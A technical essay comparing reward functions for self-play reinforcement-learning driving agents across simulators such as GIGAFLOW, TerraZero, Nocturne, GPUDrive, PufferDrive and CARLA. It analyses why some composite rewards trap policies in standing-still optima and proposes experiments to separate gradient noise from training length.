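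The most direct test would be to train one policy with fixed reward weights and one with random weights, in the same simulator and with the same number of samples, and compare their scores throughout training. GIGAFLOW's ablation without reward randomization comes close, but it compares the policies at only one training budget. Fixed weights would also make the traffic more uniform, so a lower score could reflect easier training traffic as well as the learner's less varied goals. The sample-efficiency argument covers only the effect of the learner's goals.

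### TerraZero's version of the reward

*TerraZero*, from the company Applied Intuition, is a second large test of this kind of reward. Its developers followed GIGAFLOW's design but changed several terms. The vehicle reward has twelve terms with non-zero weights. In the table, "random" means that the weight varies between agents.

| | GIGAFLOW | TerraZero, vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | +1 | +1 |
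| Collision weight | Random, 0 to 3 | Random, 0 to 3 |
| Off-road weight | Random, 0 to 3 | Random, 0 to 3 |
| Red-light weight | Random, 0 to 1 | Fixed at 3, plus a penalty for speed |
| Separate stop-line term | None | Fixed at 5 |
| Comfort weight | Random, 0 to 0.1, three limits | Random, 0 to 0.1, four limits |
| Velocity term | Same reward at any speed above 2.5 m/s | Grows in proportion to speed |
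| Timestep term | Tiny penalty while moving | Tiny reward for surviving |
| Training hardware | 8 GPUs | 16 GPUs |
| nuPlan score, reactive traffic | 93.8 | 94.19 |

The largest change is in the penalty for breaking traffic rules. Some GIGAFLOW agents lose almost nothing by running a red light, but every TerraZero vehicle loses at least 3 points. This makes TerraZero's drivers more law-abiding but removes one source of varied behaviour. TerraZero compensates with scripted road users and obstacles, including parked cars, construction zones, jaywalking pedestrians and vehicles that follow rule-based planners.

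TerraZero's policy also receives its reward weights as inputs (19 in the version that drives only vehicles), and the developers choose suitable values for each benchmark without retraining. A policy trained with one fixed reward can't be adjusted this way, so part of the benefit of reward conditioning in these comparisons may come from fitting the driving style to the test.

On nuPlan, TerraZero had fewer at-fault collisions than GIGAFLOW and a higher comfort score (97.9 versus 96.4), but made slightly less progress. On InterPlan, a set of rarer situations such as accident sites and blocked lanes, TerraZero scored 70.9, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier planner, which was rule-based. The developers credit this lead to the scripted hazards in training. They list CaRL's nuPlan score as 90.6, which comes from the version with multiplied penalties; a later version reached 93.1.

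TerraZero's lead of 0.4 points over GIGAFLOW is poor evidence that its reward is better, because TerraZero also trained on nuPlan's own road maps, added the scripted traffic, and changed how PPO selects samples and estimates returns. The result does show that a second team, using a different simulator, could reach the top of the benchmark with a summed reward of about the same size and shape.

The design does not guarantee success, since a reproduction by Sisask and colleagues performed worse than GIGAFLOW on both CARLA and Waymax. All three systems combine a reward for reaching goals with many smaller terms, so none of them shows how well self-play works without those terms.

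## How far do goal-and-collision rewards get on recorded traffic scenes?

A series of experiments on recorded traffic uses almost none of GIGAFLOW's smaller reward terms. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, agents earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or leaving the road. On 10,000 unseen scenes, they reached 99.81 percent of their goals.

However, these drives last only nine seconds, and each goal is a place a human driver reached in that time, so a sparse reward is much easier to learn from here than on a long route. The experiments also do not show that a composite reward would have failed, because none tested one under the same conditions.

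### Nocturne's shaped reward

The first paper in the series, *Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022), used a reward that included shaping. It took the start and end of each drive from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Every car follows its recording for one second. The policy then has eight seconds, or 80 steps, to bring the car within 1 metre of its recorded final position, 1 metre per second of its recorded final speed and 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of its recorded final heading. Up to 20 cars in a scene share the policy, and the rest replay their recordings. The benchmark has no traffic lights, pedestrians or cyclists.

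A car that reaches its goal earns 80 points and leaves the scene. A car that hits a road edge or another vehicle also leaves the scene, without a deduction. Vinitsky and colleagues added a shaping reward at every step:

r = 0.2 × (1 − d / d₀) + 0.2 × (1 − |v − v_goal| / 40) + 0.2 × (1 − θ / 2π)

Here d is the distance to the goal, d₀ is that distance at the start, v is the car's speed, and θ is the angle between its current and final headings. Like Roach's reward, this one has terms for speed, position and heading, but their targets come from the end of a recorded drive.

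The shaping terms add up to at most 0.6 per step, or 48 points over 80 steps, so a car always gains more by arriving than by waiting near its goal. A car that never moves still collects 0.35 per step, or 28 points in total, if its target final speed is 10 metres per second and it already points the right way. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the shaping changes which policy is best and do not require other users of the benchmark to adopt it.

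After 3 billion steps, which took about two days on one GPU, the policy reached 71.7 percent of its goals on unseen scenes and collided in 20.3 percent of cases. An imitation policy reached 25.3 percent and collided in 38.2 percent. The self-play policy failed mostly where cars had to merge or wait for each other.

Vinitsky and colleagues also trained a version without the target speed. The goal rate fell to 64.9 percent and collisions rose to 29.3 percent, even though letting cars arrive at any speed should have made the task easier. They suggest that the target speed works as a hint, since in some scenes a car can succeed just by changing smoothly from its current speed to its final one. As in the early CARLA experiments, extra guidance helped a policy that was still far from mastering its task.

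### GPUDrive drops the shaping

GPUDrive's default reward gives 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing else. The simulator also offers collision penalties and rewards based on the distance to other vehicles or the road, but Kazemkhani and colleagues did not use them in their experiments. Some common composite terms, such as a reward for staying in the middle of a lane, would have been difficult to add because the simulator has no definition of a lane.

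GPUDrive's main advance was speed. It simulates up to 2.3 million agent steps per second, or about 200,000 counting only cars that need to move. Nocturne reached at most 15,000 in the same comparison. Kazemkhani and colleagues counted a set of scenes as solved once agents reached 95 percent of their goals without colliding or leaving the road. Solving ten scenes took less than three minutes in GPUDrive and about ten hours in Nocturne.

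Kazemkhani and colleagues then trained agents on 1,000 scenes for 15 hours, and the agents reached 95 percent of their goals. This figure comes from the training scenes, so it does not measure how well the policy handles new ones. They describe the agents as "extremely aggressive" about reaching their goals, which is unsurprising because the reward had no collision penalty.

### Near-perfect scores on unseen scenes

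*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* used the same simulator and added the two penalties:

r = 1 × (goal reached) − 0.75 × (collided) − 0.75 × (off road)

A car reaches its goal by coming within 2 metres of it, at any speed, and then leaves the scene. The researchers trained a small network of about 50,000 parameters with PPO for about two billion agent steps, which took 24 hours on one GPU. They tested it on 10,000 training scenes and 10,000 unseen ones:

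| Scenes | Goals reached | Collided | Off road | Neither failed nor arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 99.84% | 0.38% | 0.26% | 0.13% |
| Unseen | 99.81% | 0.44% | 0.31% | 0.14% |

These averages include many parked cars that start next to their goals and only have to stay put. With those cars excluded from the averages, agents reached 99.4 percent of their goals, while 0.5 percent of agents collided and 0.6 percent left the road. The researchers estimate that this equals roughly one crash per 30 minutes of driving. Since a scene contains many cars, about 9 percent of the unseen scenes had at least one failure.

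The mini-batches held 16,384 samples, 16 times as many as in the CARLA run where Roach's reward failed. With two epochs, two billion samples give about 244,000 gradient steps, though the paper's settings list one billion samples, which would halve the number of steps. PPO can therefore learn from a very sparse reward with large mini-batches, at least on these scenes.

It is tempting to credit the improvement since Nocturne to the simpler reward, but much else changed:

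| | Nocturne | *Building reliable sim driving agents* |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | Up to 0.6 per step | None |
| Requirements at the goal | Position within 1 m, speed and heading | Position within 2 m |
| View of other cars | 120-degree cone, blocked by objects | All cars within 50 m |
| After a collision | The car leaves the scene | The car drives on with a penalty |
| Agent steps | 3 billion | About 2 billion |
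| Goals reached | 71.7% | 99.4% |

The amount of training does not explain the gap, since Nocturne's policy trained for more steps. The easier goals and the wider view probably explain part of it. Nobody has trained a policy with Nocturne's shaped reward in GPUDrive, so the effect of removing the shaping is unknown.

### What should happen after a crash?

How a simulator handles a crashed car affects what the policy learns from a sparse reward. An appendix to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* compares three options but gives no test results for them.

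The simulator can ignore the collision and let the car drive on, as the researchers chose for their main experiment. The car keeps encountering new situations, but it needs a penalty to discourage crashes. This penalty is risky early in training, when an agent acting at random hits a road edge far more often than it reaches its goal. The critic then underestimates future rewards, and PPO makes the actions that led to penalties, such as strong acceleration, less likely, so agents may learn to stay still.

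A simple reward can therefore also have an optimum where the agent stands still. Suppose a beginner reaches its goal cleanly in 5 percent of attempts and otherwise crashes once without arriving. Ignoring discounting, its average reward for driving is 0.05 − 0.95 × 0.75 = −0.66, while standing still earns 0. Driving earns more than standing still only if it succeeds in more than about 43 percent of attempts. The researchers recommend a large enough entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, so that agents reach some goals before they learn to stop.

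An agent that collides once and then reaches the goal scores 0.25 points, again more than it would get by standing still. This mild penalty helps agents that are still learning, but it also means that a car blocked by traffic could gain by pushing through.

Alternatively, the simulator can remove a crashed car without any penalty. The car loses its chance of reaching the goal, and there is no negative reward to push the critic's value estimates too low. At first most advantages are zero, so the policy learns little until some agents reach their goals by accident. But agents rarely experience the later parts of a scene, and early in training most disappear within ten steps, so frequent resets slow the simulator.

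The third option is for crashed cars to stop and stay in the scene. This is closest to a real collision, but the remaining agents also have to learn to drive around the wrecks.

### Why is such a sparse reward learnable here?

A sparse reward works only if the policy reaches some goals before it has learned to drive. The researchers think that agents that explore enough will inevitably reach some goals by accident early on, because the maps are small. A car may start just over 2 metres from its goal, and no goal is farther away than a human drove in nine seconds.

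The large batches also help. Before each update, the researchers collected 524,288 agent steps, enough for about 5,760 full-length drives. Even if only one drive in a thousand reached its goal early in training, PPO would have five or six successes to learn from in every batch.

Short drives also reduce how much the goal reward is discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for a goal 90 steps away is worth about 40 percent of its full value. On CaRL's 1 km training routes, a car at 30 km/h needs 1,200 steps, so a reward given only at the end would be worth about six millionths of its full value at the start. CaRL and GIGAFLOW have much longer drives, and both give some reward along the way.

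Because the goals come from recordings, nearly all of them are also reachable in the time available. But mislabelled road edges in both Nocturne and GPUDrive block 2 to 3 percent of goals, and the simulators replay the recordings of the affected cars. With so few impossible goals, a failure almost always means the policy could have driven better.

The recording's time limit also partly replaces a speed term in the reward. Vinitsky and colleagues note that without the limit, a policy could easily solve all of Nocturne's scenes by creeping forward. With it, a car has to cover the distance about as fast as the human driver did. If the human covered 90 metres in nine seconds, the car must average about 10 metres per second.

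The end of a recording can also reveal how the human driver handled the traffic. *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire et al., 2025) gives examples of recordings that end before a red light, in the middle of an intersection where the driver is giving way, and just short of an intersection. A policy that drives to such a point and stops avoids a difficult decision without understanding it. The reward is simple partly because the goals contain information that a designer would otherwise have to supply through extra reward terms. V-Max therefore gives its agents a route that continues along the road past the end of the recording.

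### More scenes and unfamiliar goals

How well the policy generalises depends on how many different scenes it has trained on. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* compares policies trained on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 scenes. With 10,000 or more, it found no significant difference in performance between training scenes and unseen ones. Nocturne's policy also needed about 10,000 scenes to close this gap, but it reached its goals much less often.

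The unseen scenes come from the same dataset as the training scenes, so they contain the same kinds of drives. Fewer than 2 percent of the agents in the dataset make a U-turn or drive in reverse, and most of those that reverse are leaving a parking space. To test less familiar driving, the researchers took 13 scenes with 27 agents and moved every goal behind its car. The share of agents that reached their goals fell from 100 to 53.5 percent. About 10 percent of agents collided, 7 percent left the road, and 42 percent avoided both but did not reach their goals.

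The researchers then continued training on those 13 scenes. Within 15 minutes, agents reached every goal, including some that required U-turns. Because the agents were tested on the same scenes they had just trained on, this shows that the policy can learn U-turns quickly but not that it can make them elsewhere. The researchers did not have to change the reward, whereas a reward with a term for following the lane's direction might have needed an exception for U-turns.

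On the ordinary test set, the policy had the most trouble with crowded scenes, distant goals and rare road layouts such as roundabouts. When a goal is far away, the nine-second limit, which replaces a speed term in the reward, pushes the car to squeeze through narrow gaps, and this leads to more collisions.

### PufferDrive and its default reward

PufferDrive is the successor to GPUDrive. Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PufferDrive 2.0*, compare the three simulators by training speed and by the time needed to reach 80 percent of goals:

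| Simulator | Training steps per second | Time to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Nocturne | 2,000 | About 48 hours |
| GPUDrive | 50,000 | About 1.7 hours |
| PufferDrive | 320,000 | About 4 minutes |

PufferDrive runs 160 times as fast as Nocturne and reaches 80 percent about 720 times sooner. Faster simulation accounts for most of the improvement, and the remaining factor of 4.5 comes from learning more per step. PufferDrive also takes about 15 minutes to reproduce the results on 10,000 scenes that took GPUDrive 24 hours.

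According to Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive simulator guide*, the default reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and −1 for leaving the road. Episodes always last 91 steps, so a car that arrives early returns to its starting point, without other agents around it, and earns 0.25 for reaching the goal again. The reward also penalizes abrupt changes of speed, but a car that braked or accelerated as hard as possible for a whole episode would lose only about 0.07 points, far less than it earns for reaching the goal.

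The penalties used to be smaller. Emerge Lab's *Simulator Guide*, an earlier version of the documentation, lists −0.5 for a collision and −0.2 for leaving the road. Even a reward with three main terms has weights that its developers have to choose.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. They trained for 20 billion steps, about ten times as many as the earlier GPUDrive experiment, and included pedestrians and cyclists. In self-play on 10,000 unseen scenes, 1.0 percent of agents collided and 0.2 percent left the road. When a single car drove among recorded humans, who do not react to it, it reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in 96.7 percent of scenes and caused a collision in 2.1 percent.

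These collision rates are no lower than those after two billion training steps, but the tasks differ too much to tell whether more training had stopped helping. The 2026 experiments mainly test whether a little human data makes the policy drive more like people, rather than whether it reaches its goals.

PufferDrive's developers also plan to add traffic lights, reward conditioning and many new rewards for law-abiding driving in version 3.0. A policy that only has to reach a point nine seconds away can do without these rewards, but a goal-and-collision reward doesn't directly encourage stopping at a red light on an empty road.

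### A comparison of three reward sets

None of the experiments with Nocturne, GPUDrive or PufferDrive described so far compares a goal-and-collision reward with a full composite one. The closest is in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), which trained two PPO policies in PufferDrive. One had a simple reward based on goals, collisions and leaving the road, and the other had ten randomly drawn reward weights, following GIGAFLOW. But only the simple-reward policy was tested as a planner, while the other only controlled the surrounding traffic, so the scores can't be used to compare the two rewards.

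V-Max does provide a comparison on Waymo scenes. Charraut and colleagues trained one car at a time while the other vehicles replayed their recordings, and tested three rewards, each of which adds terms to the one before:

- Safety: −1 for a collision, leaving the road or running a red light. Any of these also ends the episode.
- Navigation: the safety terms, plus 0.2 for each step with progress and −0.6 for each step off the route.
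- Behaviour: the navigation terms, plus 0.5 for each comfortable step, a reward of about 0.3 for driving near the speed limit and −0.6 for exceeding it.

| Reward | Drives without a failure | Collisions | Progress compared with the human | Comfort | V-Max score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 96.7% | 2.2% | 79% | 57 | 0.67 |
| Navigation | 97.3% | 1.8% | 165% | 50 | 0.86 |
| Behaviour | 96.2% | 2.5% | 200% | 35 | 0.83 |

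The navigation reward did best on safety and overall, so the simplest reward was not the best. The safety reward gives nothing for driving, and a stationary car could get the maximum of 0 if nothing hit it. The policy trained with the safety reward still covered 79 percent of the human's distance, probably because replayed vehicles run into cars that drive too slowly.

Adding the behaviour terms made driving slightly worse. Failures rose by 1.1 percentage points, more than the variation across the three seeds would suggest. Comfort fell from 50 to 35, even though the new reward includes a term for comfort and gives more reward for it than for speed. Charraut and colleagues suggest that comfort is hard to learn and that the stronger incentive to drive fast overshadowed it. The added terms also made the crash penalty smaller relative to the reward for driving. A deduction of 1 equals five steps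 of progress under the navigation reward, but only about one step of good driving under the behaviour reward.

Still, the composite reward did not collapse as Roach's did in CARLA with larger mini-batches, and its policy drove more than 96 percent of scenes without a failure. Charraut and colleagues also did not use self-play or PPO in this experiment. They trained with Soft Actor-Critic, which stores and reuses past samples, for 25 million steps with 64 samples per gradient step. In a separate benchmark, their best Soft Actor-Critic policy drove 97.4 percent of scenes without a failure and their best PPO policy 90.8 percent. They attribute this gap, which is much larger than any between the three rewards, to tuning PPO less. They tested the rewards at only one training scale, so their results don't establish whether the behaviour reward would fall further behind or catch up with more data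 and larger mini-batches.

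## Why would a composite reward fail as training grows?

Roach's five-term reward failed at a larger mini-batch size, while GIGAFLOW's nine-term reward worked, so the number of terms is a poor guide to which rewards will scale. A better guide is how much reward a car gets for standing still compared with what it gets for trying to drive early in training, though this is an inference from the results that no experiment tested directly. Jaeger and colleagues similarly think that the policy trained on Roach's reward got stuck in a local optimum, and that larger mini-batches made it harder to leave. But their results also fit a simpler explanation, that training ended too soon.

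### Standing still as a local optimum

An idle optimum is a policy of standing still that earns enough reward that small changes to it would not earn more. PPO improves a policy through many small changes, so it can get stuck there even when good driving would earn far more. Roach's reward has one idle optimum on open roads and another at traffic lights.

On a clear road, a car that stands in the middle of its lane and points the right way earns 0 per step. Its speed term is 0, and it has no position or heading penalty. Now suppose a beginner learns to accelerate before it can steer. It moves at 3 metres per second, 1 metre off centre and 0.3 radians (17 degrees) off course, so it earns

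0.5 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.3

per step. It loses another point when it strays 3.5 metres from its route, or 4 points if it hits something at that speed. To do better than standing still, the policy has to improve its speed and its steering together.

The failed policy, which began to accelerate before it could steer, behaved much like this beginner. Roach's rule against blocked cars does little to prevent this. The rule ends the episode after 90 seconds with a penalty of 1, but discounting shrinks that penalty to about 0.0001 for a car that has just stopped.

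CaRL's reward also gives 0 for standing still in CARLA. But a policy early in training, when it still drives badly, usually gets a small reward for each metre it covers and loses nothing for leaving the road, so even its first attempts to drive can score above 0.

### Waiting at green lights

Under Roach's reward, a stationary car earns 1 per step while the light is red and 0 while it is green. Jaeger and colleagues show a policy that learned to wait at a green light after about 2 million samples. Waiting is easy to learn and carries almost no risk of a collision.

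In many training runs, the policy eventually stopped doing this, but traces remained. One fully trained policy slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it was trying to catch the next red light. This is plausible under the reward. The speed term is only 0.67 at 4 metres per second, so the policy received more reward per step at a red light than while driving.

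Whether waiting pays depends on how soon the car would otherwise crash. Suppose a light is red half the time, so that waiting earns 0.5 per step on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting indefinitely has a return of

0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

A beginner that drives perfectly at 6 metres per second earns 1 per step until it crashes, when it loses 7 points. If it crashes after n steps, its return is

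100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) − 7 × 0.99ⁿ

The two returns are equal when n is about 76 steps, so a beginner that would crash within 7.6 seconds, or 45 metres, does better to wait. Removing the crash penalty would only lower the break-even point to 69 steps.

| Share of time the light is red | Return from waiting | How long a perfect driver must last |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | 35 steps (21 metres) |
| 50% | 50 | 76 steps (45 metres) |
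| 75% | 75 | 145 steps (87 metres) |

The last row is close to conditions in the CARLA town where Toromanoff and colleagues found that traffic lights were green about 25 percent of the time. A real beginner also weaves and drives at the wrong speed, so it would have to last longer than the table suggests.

These averages ignore the timing of the lights, which matters because the car must decide whether to go just as its reward for waiting stops. If red and green each last 10 seconds, the return from waiting is 27 when the light turns green, and a perfect driver must last 38 steps to beat it. If green lasts 5 seconds and red 15, the return from waiting is 54 and the driver must last 85 steps. Waiting is therefore most tempting when green phases are short, and Jaeger and colleagues say that CARLA's lights are often green only briefly.

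### Do larger mini-batches remove useful noise?

With a mini-batch size of 256, the same reward produced a policy that drove, so an optimum in which the car stays idle cannot fully explain the failure. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger mini-batches smooth the gradient and make the policy more likely to stay in a local optimum, but they report no measurements of gradient noise.

Each gradient is an average over the samples in a mini-batch, so it differs from the true gradient by chance. If single samples have standard deviation σ, the average of B independent samples has standard deviation σ / √B. Increasing the batch from 256 to 1,024 samples halves the noise, and increasing it from 256 to 16,384 divides the noise by eight.

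For example, suppose the true gradient pushes a stationary car's policy towards braking with strength 1, and single samples vary around that value with a standard deviation of 40:

| Mini-batch | Noise in the average | Steps that push towards accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2.5 | 34% |
| 1,024 | 1.25 | 21% |
| 16,384 | 0.31 | Less than 0.1% |

If the policy needed ten steps in a row towards accelerating before driving became rewarding, that sequence would be about 130 times rarer at 1,024 than at 256. A modest reduction in noise can therefore make an escape much less likely.

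In practice the noise falls more slowly than this because the samples are not independent. With the smaller mini-batch, PPO collected 128 consecutive steps from each of eight simulators, or 12.8 seconds of driving per car, and neighbouring steps are similar. The policy also chooses its actions partly at random, and a larger mini-batch does not directly reduce that randomness. A car that has mostly learned to stand still may occasionally press the accelerator, and PPO can learn from the result.

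Noise can also be harmful, which may be why the route-completion reward worked better with the larger mini-batch. That reward provides less information about each action, so averaging over more samples probably made its weak signal easier to detect.

GIGAFLOW's mini-batches were 1,000 times larger than Roach's original ones, which by the same formula would reduce the noise by a factor of about 32, yet its policy still learned to drive. Less noisy gradients do not stop PPO from learning in general, so the noise explanation works only if something can also trap the policy, such as an idle optimum.

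### Did training end too soon?

The failed policy had only a quarter as many gradient steps as the policy that learned to drive with the same reward, and the learning-rate schedule makes this shortage more serious. The Atari settings lower the learning rate linearly over the run, conventionally to zero. The failed policy began to accelerate at the end of training, when its gradient steps were becoming too small to change much.

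The sum of the learning rates over all training steps is one rough measure of how far training can move a policy. By this measure, the entire run with a mini-batch size of 1,024 equals the first 1.3 million samples of the run with a size of 256. The policy that waited at a green light had already trained on about 2 million samples. If it used the Atari settings and the smaller mini-batch, it was still exploiting an idle optimum after more learning than the failed policy received in total.

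Jaeger and colleagues do not say which settings that policy used. If it used Roach's original settings, it would have had only about a third as much learning as the failed policy, and the comparison would not support this explanation. It had also presumably learned to drive up to the light where it waited, so it may have been ahead of a policy that could not steer.

GIGAFLOW's agents started slowly too. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give the total distance driven at three points in training, from which one can calculate the average speed in each stage:

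| Agent steps | Distance driven in this stage | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 billion | 3 million km | 3.6 km/h |
| Next 90 billion | 87 million km | 11.6 km/h |
| Last 900 billion | 1,510 million km | 20.1 km/h |

During the first 1 percent of GIGAFLOW's training, the average agent moved at walking pace. Crashes and traffic jams, as well as idling, may explain this. If the filter kept 10 to 20 percent of samples, this stage took roughly 12,000 to 23,000 gradient steps, while training went on for more than two million. A composite reward can therefore produce slow traffic for many thousands of steps and still eventually succeed.

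But the policy trained on the route-completion reward had equally few steps and still learned to drive, so Roach's reward was at least slower to learn from at that mini-batch size. An optimum where the car stays idle could have slowed learning. If so, extra training would help only if the policy could still escape that optimum.

### Can hand-written rules explain the collapse?

Roach's target speed is the clearest example of the limit that Jaeger and colleagues see in hand-written rules. The target never exceeds 6 metres per second, so a car driving at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) on a clear road gets a speed term of 0, the same as a stationary car. On longest6 v2, Roach drove too slowly for its surroundings about four times as often as CaRL.

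Such a cap would stop a good policy from getting better, but it does not explain why training failed only with the larger mini-batch, since the rules were the same in both runs. Slow driving does not rule out a high score either. PDM-Lite was penalized for low speed slightly more often than Roach and still had the best Driving Score in the comparison. The cap might matter if someone trained a policy with Roach's reward on hundreds of millions of samples, but the failed policy was far below it.

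### What the shaping theorem says about waiting

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. This method adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is the value that the designer gives each situation. They also proved that any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in some environments.

To see why the formula works, add up the shaping reward over a drive of N steps. Each situation's value counts once as a gain when the car arrives and once as a loss when it leaves. With discounting these cancel exactly, which leaves

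total shaping = γᴺ × Φ(last situation) − Φ(first situation)

If Φ is zero after the episode ends, only Φ's value in the first situation remains. The policy cannot change where it started, so the shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return.

A reward for progress nearly has the form of potential-based shaping. If we ignore discounting and let Φ be the percentage of the route completed, the shaping reward is the progress made in each step, which is CaRL's CARLA reward without its penalties. The car cannot collect reward for the same stretch twice, and waiting adds nothing.

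The match is not exact, because the theorem requires Φ to return to zero when the episode ends. A car that crashed halfway would have to lose its 50 points, whereas CaRL deducts 1. Discounting is another difference. Neither difference means CaRL rewards the wrong thing, because route completion is part of what the benchmark measures.

No choice of Φ can reproduce a reward for matching a speed, such as Roach's speed term. Suppose two cars arrive at the same green light. One drives through, while the other lets the light change, waits through 30 seconds of red and then follows. Both end up in the same place at the same speed, so a potential-based reward without discounting would give them the same total. Roach's speed term gives the second car about 300 extra points for its 300 steps at the red light.

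The theorem can help a designer find terms that reward waiting, but it concerns which policy is best, not whether PPO will find it. Roach used the same reward at both mini-batch sizes, so the best policy was also the same. GIGAFLOW's lane and velocity terms also lack the potential-based form, yet they did not stop its policy from learning to drive. The total reward such a term can contribute matters as well as its form.

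### How GIGAFLOW's agents avoided getting stuck

Standing still earns very little under GIGAFLOW's reward. With the weights that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used to test for safe driving, a stationary car in its preferred lane position earns

0.0038 × 0.05 × e⁰·⁵ ≈ 0.00031

points per second for its position. It earns another 0.025 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.00006 for pointing along the lane. Together these come to about 0.00011 per training step, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the return from standing still indefinitely is about 0.11. Reaching a single goal is worth 1, or 0.82 if the goal is a minute away.

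The random weights make this return vary from about 0.006 to 0.2 between agents. Even at the top of that range, an agent would gain far more from reaching one goal than from standing still for the rest of its life. The velocity term gives agents another reason to move, because driving along the lane at more than 2.5 metres per second earns a return of up to 0.75, even if the agent never reaches a goal.

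However, this calculation leaves out the large penalties beginners incur by crashing. If every attempt ended either at a goal or in a crash at 5 metres per second, an agent with the highest collision weight would gain from trying only if it succeeded more than about 80 percent of the time. With a collision weight of zero, the threshold would be 41 percent. Both figures ignore discounting and the velocity term. Beginners with a high collision weight would therefore do better to stand still, so GIGAFLOW's agents cannot have kept moving only because idling earned little.

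Reward conditioning probably helped. Some agents had collision and off-road weights close to zero, so early mistakes reduced their reward only slightly. All agents share one network, so what these agents learned about steering was also available to agents with higher weights. In Sisask and colleagues' similar system, a collision ends an agent's drive only if the agent's collision weight is at least 0.5, so agents with lower weights can keep driving and learning after a crash.

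Self-play may also have made standing still less safe. GIGAFLOW's collision penalty applies to stationary cars too, so an agent that stops among others still learning to drive can be penalized when one of them hits it. This pressure would disappear if every agent stood still, because there would be no collisions. Random reward weights make that less likely, because moving always risks a smaller penalty for some agents than for others. No ablation tests this explanation.

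Early snapshots of the policy show no sign of a collapse. After 100 million agent steps, agents in a test scene drove out of their lanes and crashed. But this snapshot may show little more than an untrained policy, because GIGAFLOW collected roughly 330 million steps before each round of learning. The snapshot at a billion steps is more informative. After only about three rounds of learning, the agents already drove forward and avoided collisions, though they could not yet merge across several lanes.

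### Why the added terms worked in nuPlan

PPO learned to drive well with both of CaRL's nuPlan rewards, although both should clearly favor an idle optimum, in which the car stays still. A stationary car can collect 69 percent of the maximum reward when the terms are added and 60 percent when the penalties are multiplied.

Jaeger and colleagues credit the moving start and the danger from replayed traffic, and the moving start is probably more important. The policy can choose anything from braking at 3.2 metres per second squared to accelerating at 2.4. If an untrained policy chooses values around the middle of that range, it brakes at no more than about 0.4 on average. A car that starts at 10 metres per second and brakes that hard would still be moving at 4 metres per second when the 15-second scene ends, after covering about 105 metres. The policy therefore makes progress before any training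 and would have to learn to stand still.

The danger from replayed traffic is a weaker reason. Half of the training scenes used rule-following vehicles, which should brake behind a stopped car. The nuPlan reward also ignores collisions while the learning car is stationary, so being hit then does not end the episode. The car can still lose the time-to-collision part of its reward, up to 31 percent of the total, which may discourage it from stopping in front of fast traffic.

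### Number of terms or reward for standing still?

The table compares standing still with good driving under each reward. For GIGAFLOW and the system built by Sisask and colleagues, the shares use the weights from their tests and ignore discounting.

| Reward | Main terms | Standing still, as a share of good driving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach, CARLA | 5 | 0% on a clear road, 50% at a light that is red half the time | Failed at the larger mini-batch |
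| CaRL with added terms, CARLA | 4 | 69% | Worse driving in preliminary tests |
| CaRL with added terms, nuPlan | 4 | 69% | Best CaRL score |
| CaRL with multiplied penalties, CARLA | 1 | 0% | Improved with scale |
| Sisask and colleagues | 8 | 5% | Learned to drive, below GIGAFLOW's level |
| GIGAFLOW | 9 | 2% | Worked at very large mini-batches |

The two rewards with the most terms both produced working drivers, so the number of terms does not predict which rewards fail. The reward for standing still is a better predictor, but it needs two qualifications.

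The nuPlan result shows that an idle optimum does little harm if the policy does not start near it. The same four reward terms worked in nuPlan, where the car was already moving, but made driving worse in CARLA, where it had to set off by itself. This is the closest the evidence comes to a controlled comparison, though Jaeger and colleagues give no figures for the CARLA result.

On a clear road, Roach's reward and CaRL's both give 0 for standing still. A policy that is still learning to drive usually gets a negative reward for moving under Roach's and a slightly positive one under CaRL's. The useful comparison is therefore between standing still and driving badly, because a policy must go through a stage of bad driving to improve.

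Training is more likely to fail when a beginner loses more reward by driving than by standing still. A policy can still learn to drive under these conditions if it succeeds by chance often enough. This happened in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, where agents reached enough goals by accident to learn from them.

A car may also stop for reasons other than an idle optimum. Sisask and colleagues' policies became blocked in 17 percent of CARLA scenarios, which the researchers attribute to stand-offs with oncoming vehicles and to tight turns unlike those in training. An idle optimum is an unlikely cause because, under their reward, a car earns about 20 times as much by driving to the next waypoint as by standing still for the same time.

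### An experiment to separate the explanations

Two more training runs with Roach's reward could separate gradient noise from the number of updates. Both would collect data in the same way as the failed run, but each would change only one side of the problem:

| Run | Samples | Gradient steps | If noise is the cause | If too few updates is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute each gradient from a random quarter of the 1,024 samples | 10 million | 39,000 | Learns to drive | Fails again |
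| Use all 1,024 samples and train four times as long | 40 million | 156,000 | Probably stays stuck | Learns to drive |

The first run restores most of the noise of a 256-sample mini-batch without adding gradient steps. The second restores the number of steps while keeping the gradients smooth, and its learning rate should fall over the longer run. If both runs succeed, either extra noise or extra time is enough to escape. If both fail, the policy may need the two together, or the cause may be something else.

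Three further runs, each with mini-batches of 1,024 and 10 million samples, would test the idle optimum itself:

- Moving start: keep Roach's reward unchanged, but start each car at 5 metres per second.
- No reward for waiting: keep all five terms, but set the speed term to zero whenever the car is stationary.
- Paid idling: use CaRL's route-completion reward and add 0.04 points for every step the car stands still, about half of what it earns by driving at 30 km/h.

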